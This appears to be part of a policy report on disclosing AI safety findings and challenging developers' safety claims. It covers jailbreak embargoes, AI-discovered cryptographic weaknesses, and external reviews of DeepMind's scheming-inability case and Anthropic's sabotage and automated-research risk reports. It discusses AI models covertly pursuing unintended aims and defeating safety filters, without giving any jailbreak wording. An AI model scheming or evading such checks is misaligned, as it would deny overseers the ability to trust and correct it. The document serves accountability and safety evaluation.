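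People who find flaws disagree about how many others to tell in private. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. FLARE-AI is designed to send one report to many recipients.

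Telling too few people also causes problems. Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in most modern processors, stayed under embargo for 216 days before they became public in January 2018. CERT learned of them only when the public did. It first advised people to replace their processors, which was impractical, and soon changed its advice to installing updates.

For the jailbreak that affects four companies, the student would do best to set one publication date for all of them and tell each that the others know. No company should be able to delay publication just by being slow. If one company thinks the jailbreak is harmless, she still shouldn't publish the wording at once, because that would expose the other three.

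### Models that can't be patched, or that change quietly

Flaws in an AI model are harder to fix than those in ordinary software, which a programmer can often repair by changing a few lines. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, called weights, and nobody can reliably find the ones responsible for a particular failure. Retraining takes time and may cause new problems. A developer can more quickly add a filter or restrict who may use the model. If it has released the weights for anyone to download, though, people will keep their copies whatever it does. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the company agrees a timeline with the maker when the maker can't fix a flaw in 30 or 45 days.

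A developer can correct a false claim without retraining its model. Even if changing the model's behavior takes six months, the developer can amend the system card within a week. A challenge to a safety claim therefore needs a short deadline for correcting the claim and a longer one for fixing the model. Otherwise, the developer can use the difficulty of the fix as an excuse to leave a false statement in place.

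A hosted model raises the opposite problem, because its developer can change it overnight without telling anyone. If the student's jailbreak stopped working in April, the developer could truthfully say that it can't reproduce her result. Her result would still be evidence that the safety claim was false in March, when people were relying on it.

She may not be able to tell whether anything has changed. Twenty failures in a row would be strong evidence of a change if the jailbreak used to work half the time. But if it used to work only 5% of the time, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row with no change (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The developer may also have blocked her exact wording but left close variants working, so she should hold a few variants back for a second test.

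Software security has a similar problem. Silvanovich writes that it is especially hard to settle whether a maker has fixed code that outsiders can't see, and that Project Zero often has to contact the maker several times about one flaw. Under the new policy, the team still tracks fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them. That would suit hosted models well, because a developer's claim to have fixed the problem would not change the publication date. Developers should also record every change to a model or its filters, and keep the old version available to an adjudicator until the dispute ends.

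### Publishing while the facts are in dispute

In the United States, people harmed by a product can report the harm at SaferProducts.gov, even if they have no technical finding to disclose. The Consumer Product Safety Commission opened this public database in March 2011, after Congress ordered it in 2008. Consumers, doctors, government agencies, child-care providers and emergency services can all file reports. A report must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer, and include the reporter's contact details and a statement that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The commission doesn't publish the reporter's name, and gives it to the manufacturer only if the reporter agrees.

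By law, the commission should send the report to the manufacturer within five business days, if practicable. It must then publish the report within ten business days of sending it. In the meantime, the manufacturer can submit a comment to appear alongside the report, ask the commission to withhold trade secrets, or claim that the report is materially inaccurate. A 2011 amendment lets the commission delay publication for up to five more days to consider an inaccuracy claim. If it hasn't decided by then, it publishes anyway. If it later finds that a published report was materially inaccurate, it has seven business days to correct or remove the report.

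An error is material only if it could affect a reasonable consumer's decisions about the product, for example by naming the wrong manufacturer. The manufacturer has to prove such an error. The database also carries a warning that the commission doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the reports.

A manufacturer gains nothing here by staying silent, since the commission publishes the report either way, but it can still sue to block publication. In 2011 a company did so over a report that linked its product to an infant's death. A federal judge in Maryland ruled the following year that the report was misleading and barred the commission from publishing it. He also let the company stay anonymous and sealed much of the case. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the public should have had access to the records and the company's name.

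A similar database for AI would suit relatives of people harmed by a chatbot, because they could report what happened without reproducing it. It would be less useful to the woman with the faked photograph, who can't name the maker. A campaign could also flood it, as happened to the Federal Communications Commission, though requiring contact details would make reports easier to check. Readers could learn from the reports that a problem existed, but they couldn't tell from the number of reports how common it was.

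### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some findings remain dangerous long after any reasonable deadline. In 2026 AI companies faced this problem with findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, and they handled some findings differently from others.

In July, Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to delay publication.

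In November Anthropic had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new post-quantum encryption standards, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. On November 16 it gave the results to several outside cryptographers in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a break in encryption. The group launched amid online speculation that AI had broken encryption, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026).

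Anthropic published the lattice results on November 30, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its view the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, but expected somebody to improve the attack soon.

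The most serious findings are still secret. On December 2 the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, and didn't say which cryptography was affected. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

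The companies also wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", a safety claim that hardly anyone outside the companies and the government can check.

#### Should the research slow down?

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News and based on anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is reportedly considering whether to require researchers to hold security clearances for such work and to show it significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions.

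*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that people who find dangerous results should disclose them carefully, and that defenders may need time to prepare, but argues against slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less testing means less reason for trust. It is also impossible to confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, their rivals can carry on, and defenders will learn of the next weakness later. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

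Someone could also steal a discovery and do harm with it before anyone puts it to good use. How much this matters depends on how soon others would find the same weakness and how long it takes to replace the affected systems. Suppose replacement takes six months from the day defenders learn of a weakness, and a rival finds it three months after defenders could have. If defenders start at once, people are exposed for three months. If a pause delays the discovery by two months, they are exposed for five. The pause helps only if it prevents a theft, or if the rival would have taken much longer without a leak. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, Goldwasser has the stronger argument. A pause is easier to defend for work on biological weapons,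 where a defence can take years and there may be no equivalent of switching to a new standard.

#### Between silence and full publication

A company can announce that it has found a problem but withhold the details, as the government did on December 2. This warns people quickly, but it can confuse them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the next day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how people guessed at the missing details. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. One programmer tried to infer the details from which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged.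 Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

Project Zero's notices cause less trouble because they name the product and the date when more details will follow. Naming the product reveals little, since attackers already assume that complex software has flaws. Naming a broken encryption algorithm reveals more, because it shows rival mathematicians where to look. A jailbreak notice is closer to the software case, so the developer could name the model and the safeguard that failed, tell customers what to do and keep the jailbreak's wording secret.

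Restricting access means giving the details of a weakness only to people who need them to repair it. Deciding who those people are is difficult. The NSA defends American systems but also breaks other people's codes, so it could benefit if a weakness stays unrepaired. According to Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

A finder can also delay publishing the details until a set date. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no date for publishing their methods. The finder can publish a digital fingerprint of the full report at the start, to show later that nobody has rewritten the finding. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing one word would change the code. Someone other than the developer should have to agree to any postponement, because otherwise the developer could delay publication for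 as long as the finding is embarrassing.

The remaining option is for a trusted reader to see all the evidence and tell the public whether the conclusion holds. This can be quick, as the cryptographers needed only two weeks for a first assessment of the lattice results. For a challenge about biological weapons, a reader could confirm that a jailbreak had defeated the developer's filter in, say, 12 of 50 attempts, and nobody else would need to see the jailbreak's wording.

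But the reader has to be free to report bad news. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the secret weaknesses have sworn not to discuss them and would risk losing access if they did. A reader in that position can't correct a company that understates the danger. The agreement should therefore specify in advance which technical details the reader must keep secret, and let the reader publish the verdict without the company's approval.

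## Expert review of a complete safety case

Reviewing a complete safety case takes longer than confirming that a jailbreak works, which a reader can do in an afternoon. A safety case may contain dozens of claims, and the overall argument can fail even when each claim looks reasonable. Reviewers have to work out how the claims fit together, often using documents that the developer hasn't published.

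### Taking an argument apart

Reviewers begin by drawing the argument as a tree. The claim the developer wants people to accept goes at the top, the smaller claims meant to establish it go below, and the evidence, such as test results, goes at the bottom. They also write down why each set of smaller claims would be enough to prove the one above, a step that is easy to omit. Engineers call this layout Claims, Arguments, Evidence, or CAE.

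*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The supporting claims are that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Laying out the argument this way makes gaps easier to spot. A reviewer can ask whether every attack is either conventional or novel, what counts as realistic, and whether the developer tested the model with the tools that a real attacker would connect to it.

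Each of these questions can become a defeater if the reviewer can explain which step it affects and why. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, for example with a record of the model carrying out an attack that the developer said it couldn't. Others show only that the evidence is too weak, perhaps because the test was set up so badly that even a capable model would have failed. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, narrow the claim, or accept that some doubt remains and explain why it is tolerable.

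A *counter-case* arranges the important defeaters into a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A list of 40 defeaters doesn't show whether the conclusion is in doubt, since most of them may be trivial. In the hacking example, a reviewer might argue that customers can connect the model to software that runs its code and reports the errors, that models do much better with such software, and that the developer tested the model without it. If all three statements are true, the test results don't support the top claim for the product that people will use. To answer the counter-case, the developer has to refute one of the three statements or test again.

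Barrett and colleagues recommend that one group write the safety case and that challengers inside and outside the company have the explicit job of finding flaws in it. The inside challengers know the system and can read confidential material, so they can deal with the obvious mistakes before an outsider spends time on them. But they are likely to share the writers' assumptions, and Barrett and colleagues don't think a search for defeaters is comprehensive or credible without outsiders. If there are too many doubts to pursue at once, the developer can rank them by how far each would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it breaks the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to settle.

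### How much doubt is left

Some doubt will remain after even a good review, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the hacking case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and reviewers have the same confidence *c* in each, then

confidence in the whole = *c*^7

To be 95% confident in the whole, the reviewers would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven components (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). If they were 95% confident in each, they would be only about 70% confident in the whole. A complete safety case has many more components. With 50 of them, reviewers who were 99.3% confident in each would still be only about 70% confident in the whole.

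Barrett and colleagues also tried adding up the doubts instead. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%, nearly the same answer here. Adding doesn't require the components to be independent, because the chance that at least one of them fails can't be more than the sum of their separate chances of failing.

A developer can strengthen the case for a claim by supporting it with two different arguments. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both rely on the same test results, a single flaw in the tests could invalidate both.

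Probably no one can tell 99.3% confidence from 98% for a claim like "our testers drew out the model's full abilities". Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate such probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong. They concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying can improve the safety case. The arithmetic is also useful to a challenger. If a company is nearly certain of a conclusion that depends on 50 separate steps, the challenger can ask how it became so sure of each step.

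### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), six reviewers applied this approach to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, and the whole review took roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

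DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in).
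2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers had to look for problems in the premises or in the meaning of the words. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Later, two of them went through the logic element by element, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising into structured arguments.

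The reviewers thought well of much of the safety case. DeepMind had been unusually explicit about the structure of its argument and some possible defeaters, and had released its tests for others to use.

#### What the claim covered

DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and wrote that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to state what scale of harm it means. They defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a threshold like this, a critic couldn't know whether a $500 million loss counted against the claim.

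The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools and filters. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. The case also included no argument about how long it would stay valid. Developers are improving some of the abilities that the case assumes a model lacks, because those abilities make products more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to explain what observation would make the case invalid.

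It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. If the release depended on the safety case, a flawed step in the argument is a reason to reconsider the release. If it was only research, DeepMind could accept every criticism and need to change only the paper.

#### How well the evidence supported it

DeepMind supported its first premise by arguing that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy. They also read the papers DeepMind cited to show that situational awareness is necessary, and they thought these supported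 at most the weaker claim that it comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

They then looked for counter-examples and found incidents that caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders.

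Knight Capital's loss is too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but CrowdStrike's failure is large enough, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind could fairly reply that these were accidents and that it had meant deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence for that narrower claim.

The second premise depends on tests in which the model attempted stand-in tasks. A failed test supports a claim of inability only if a capable model would probably have passed. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without the ability fails the test 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would also fail 60% of the time, because the test is confusing or the testers prompted it badly, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence that the ability is missing from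 50% to only about 62%. If a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, a failure raises it to about 95%.

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's tests this way. They valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, but didn't find the outputs directly useful. More generally, the team found that DeepMind had not incorporated its evidence into the argument in the way CAE requires. Some of the breaches they listed are less serious than others. For example, they objected to the "at least one of these" form of the second premise, but a conclusion can follow from a premise of that kind.

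The main weakness of the exercise is that it had only one round. A defeater that nobody has tried to answer is still an open question, and DeepMind may have had a definition of severe harm or an analysis of hazards in documents it didn't publish. If DeepMind had answered each defeater and the reviewers had judged the answers, readers would know which doubts remained.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

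METR has worked much more closely with Anthropic. Its first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and agreed with its assessment.

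Anthropic revised its next report on this risk, about Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) therefore published two reviews in March, one of the February 11 version and one of the revised March 3 version. Without the first review, readers could not have seen what Anthropic changed after hearing from its critics. In May, METR also published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. This time METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

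#### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold.

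Anthropic inferred from this that the model was not close to fully automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that the risk from automated research was low in all of them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* classes each doubt about this argument as minor, significant or critical. METR found no critical doubts, which would have made it disagree with the conclusion, but it found several significant ones. The first concerns the survey's answer options. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even if every respondent had chosen "unlikely", the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

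Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Any misunderstandings among the other 11 would have gone unnoticed, so the corrections could only make the model look safer.

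The survey's framing may have pushed in the same direction. Staff read in its opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether to rule out a higher risk level, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called this and the small number of respondents minor issues. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had learned from controlled experiments with software developers.

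Even a perfect survey would have left two significant doubts. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in each field. Second, a model could be dangerous without replacing every researcher. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

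#### What the updated review changed

During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five staff members had never directly answered the question, though the company had counted this person as believing the model did not meet the threshold. METR called this a significant issue in its original review and suggested a more accurate summary, that one participant did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It also noted, as a minor issue, that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

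METR expected Anthropic to correct both passages, so its updated review dropped these two issues and kept the other seven, four of them significant. METR had seen a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence and now saw none, but it still found the evidence inadequate. Even with the miscounted answer corrected, 16 survey answers of "below 50%" are not evidence of a very low risk. METR advised readers to consult the original review.

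METR also suggested how Anthropic could get better evidence. A future survey could offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It could also include more respondents, use more neutral wording, and report how long each person had used the model. METR also wanted the company to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

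#### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in the original report.

Months of safe public use can't justify the earlier decision to begin it, even though Anthropic turned out to be right. The public could still easily see the outcome as fully vindicating the company. Someone who had challenged the argument in February would have had a good case, and the later evidence wouldn't have made that challenge mistaken.

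The review also took nine weeks, a long time for a document about a fast-moving risk. METR started on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published on May 8. Neither the February report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April.

### The verdicts on the August report

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of a risk report but had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi. METR reviewed two sections of that report by agreement with the company.

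Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication review.

METR examined the section on automated research much more closely. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it disagreed about how close those models were to the early warning threshold, and thought they had plausibly crossed it.

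The difference between the public and private versions of the report helps explain why. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it did not include how uncertain that estimate was or how close it was to two.

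Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team thought that in October the company was improving them at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Part of the reasoning is public. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

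Most of the evidence that persuaded METR is missing from the published version. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Even readers who fully trust METR therefore can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusion from the same documents.

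According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. The second reason could serve safety as well as Anthropic's own interests, because helping competitors speed up could increase the risk being assessed. But it applies to nearly all evidence of how fast a company is moving, so it would justify hiding the best evidence in every future review of this kind.

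In a later commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

### The access terms of October 2026

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's May and October reviews. It made no redactions in either, and METR said in May that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. For a shorter evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

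On October 15 Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It would let evaluators see far more than the public and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks". It wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

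Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement at length. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it designs its models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

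The right to criticise redactions is useful because it makes excessive secrecy embarrassing. If METR wrote that Anthropic had hidden a damaging result without good reason, readers would know something was wrong even though they couldn't see the result. The right is less useful if METR is reluctant to use it, or if the hidden material is so complicated that a complaint about it means little to anyone else.

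It is too early to tell how narrow the categories will be in practice. METR's access for the November assessment began in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A review carried out entirely under the October terms would be a much better test.

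### What invited reviewers see, and who invites them

The February review gives some idea of how much access helps reviewers. Four of the nine issues in METR's original version depended on the private text of the survey or on Anthropic's answers to questions. These were the missing answer, the omitted word "modest", the options that went no lower than 50%, and the leading headings. No outsider could have found the missing answer from the report alone.

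A careful reader could have raised the other five issues using published documents. These include both gaps in the reasoning, which were at least as important as anything METR found in private. This is a good argument for letting uninvited critics submit defeaters too. They can examine the logic, while invited reviewers can check whether the underlying facts are accurate.

For the November assessment, METR saw scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed staff. It also learned when the company's employees had started using models it never released to the public. Without such dates, an outsider who tracks the company's progress through its public releases will miss its most advanced work.

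However, the developer decides who gets to see all this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, strong social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these would have to decline the audit.

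METR publicly criticised Anthropic in May, when the company could still have vetoed the review, which is evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever it is shown. But a company's choice of reviewer can weaken a review even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a company can choose among ten competent groups, five of which tend to find its arguments persuasive. It will probably prefer one of those five, and readers will never hear from the others. Criticism from an invited reviewer should therefore count for more than approval.

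Dependence on access is a subtler problem. METR did its September evaluation unpaid, and METR's *Updates* list commitments of about $71 million from funders over six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money, but it does need developers to give it access again. A group that has built its work around inside access could lose it by giving a harsh verdict, and neither the group nor anyone else can easily tell whether this affects how it phrases a doubtful finding.

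Money is a more direct concern with Accenture, a consulting firm that places evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for this work while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. With that much money at stake, Accenture would find it harder than METR to publish a verdict that Anthropic disliked.

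Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information verify frontier AI developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Such reviews now happen by invitation, and the proposal would make them more like financial audits. But auditors would need claims precise enough to verify and standards that people accept.

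Neither a complete safety case nor an expert review of one exists yet, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult questions. They could also tell which evaluators do good work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

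Cotra's approach and a formal review of a safety case can support each other. Trying to write down a defeater often shows which experiment is missing, as METR found when it asked how Anthropic knew that AI research was an early proxy for other fields. But her approach depends on publication, and the assessment her colleagues at METR published about six weeks later had to leave out most of its best evidence.

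## Who decides when the parties disagree

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how close Anthropic's July models were to the early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish its opinion, but nobody had the power or the duty to settle the disagreement.

People who catalogue software flaws, write web standards and license nuclear reactors have been settling similar disputes for years. Their systems differ in who decides, who appoints the deciders, what information they may see, whether they publish their reasons, how long they take, whether the loser can appeal and what a ruling can change. Whether a company can keep selling a model during a dispute also matters, because if it can, it has little reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

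### A disputed entry in the flaw catalogue

Suppose someone finds a weakness in a piece of software and wants it listed in the public CVE catalogue, but the maker says it isn't a vulnerability. The CVE programme leaves the first decision to a *numbering authority*, an organisation with the right to add entries for certain products. Many software makers are the numbering authority for their own products, so the finder often has to persuade the maker first.

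Under the dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022), anyone disputing a numbering authority's decision must first raise it with that authority, even if the authority has an obvious interest in the outcome. Someone who can't resolve the dispute there can take it to the authority's Root, an organisation that oversees a group of numbering authorities, and then to a Top-Level Root such as MITRE. The software company Red Hat, which is a Root, commits in its appeals process to determine whether a complaint about one of its numbering authorities is accurate. Anyone who disagrees with its determination can go to MITRE.

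Stenberg, posting as bagder, described a dispute between the curl team and a reporter who insisted that a flaw deserved a catalogue entry. The team accepted that there was a flaw but didn't think it belonged in the catalogue, "because of the circumstances". The reporter escalated, and MITRE told the team that it had opened the formal dispute procedure. Both sides agreed about what the code did, so MITRE had to decide how much the flaw mattered, and running the code again would not have helped.

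In an earlier dispute over curl, the maintainers contested an entry that already existed. In 2023 somebody obtained an entry for an old bug in how curl handles very long waits between retries, and the National Vulnerability Database first scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg said it wasn't a security problem and asked MITRE to reject the entry. MITRE kept it but labelled it *disputed*, and the score later fell to 3.3.

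A disputed entry stays in the catalogue with a note that somebody contests it. Nobody should use a *rejected* entry any more, but its number remains so that people who find an old reference can learn what happened. VulDB, a vulnerability database and numbering authority, rejects entries that are entirely wrong. For other disputes, it quotes or paraphrases the objector's reasons.

The disputed label would be easy to copy. If the student's jailbreak contradicted a sentence in a system card, the developer could mark that sentence as disputed and link to her evidence within days, long before anyone ruled on it. A customer deciding whether to rely on the filter would at least know that the claim was contested. The developer shouldn't control the label, though. Challengers should also have to show some evidence to get it, because otherwise critics could have any sentence in the card marked as disputed.

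MITRE finds that disputes are more common after an entry is public than before. Disputes after publication can arise when the maker had no process for handling reports or the two sides had trouble communicating, but sometimes makers and finders just disagree. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a numbering authority acting for a researcher disputed how the vendor, also a numbering authority, had handled a report. MITRE put the two in touch, but they disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability. After a request for more time to work it out with the researcher and the software's maintainer, the authority that had brought the dispute published the entry itself, despite the vendor's refusal.

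Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a security firm, tried to dispute an entry about a WordPress plugin because the entry lacked the basic details needed to check whether there had ever been a vulnerability. The policy listed incomplete information as a ground for dispute, but the firm afterwards called the process broken. This is one dissatisfied user's account, but it suggests that a right to dispute a record is of little use if the record doesn't have to contain evidence that anyone can examine.

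Even a finder who wins the dispute gets only a catalogue entry. MITRE can't make the maker fix the flaw, but the entry puts pressure on the maker because many organisations check their software against the catalogue.

#### Mediation

Disputes on bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne are often about money. A finder who thinks a company wrongly closed her report can ask HackerOne to mediate. Someone at the platform reads the exchange, hears from both sides and may persuade the company to look again. But the company, which is the platform's customer, still decides whether to accept the report and how much to pay.

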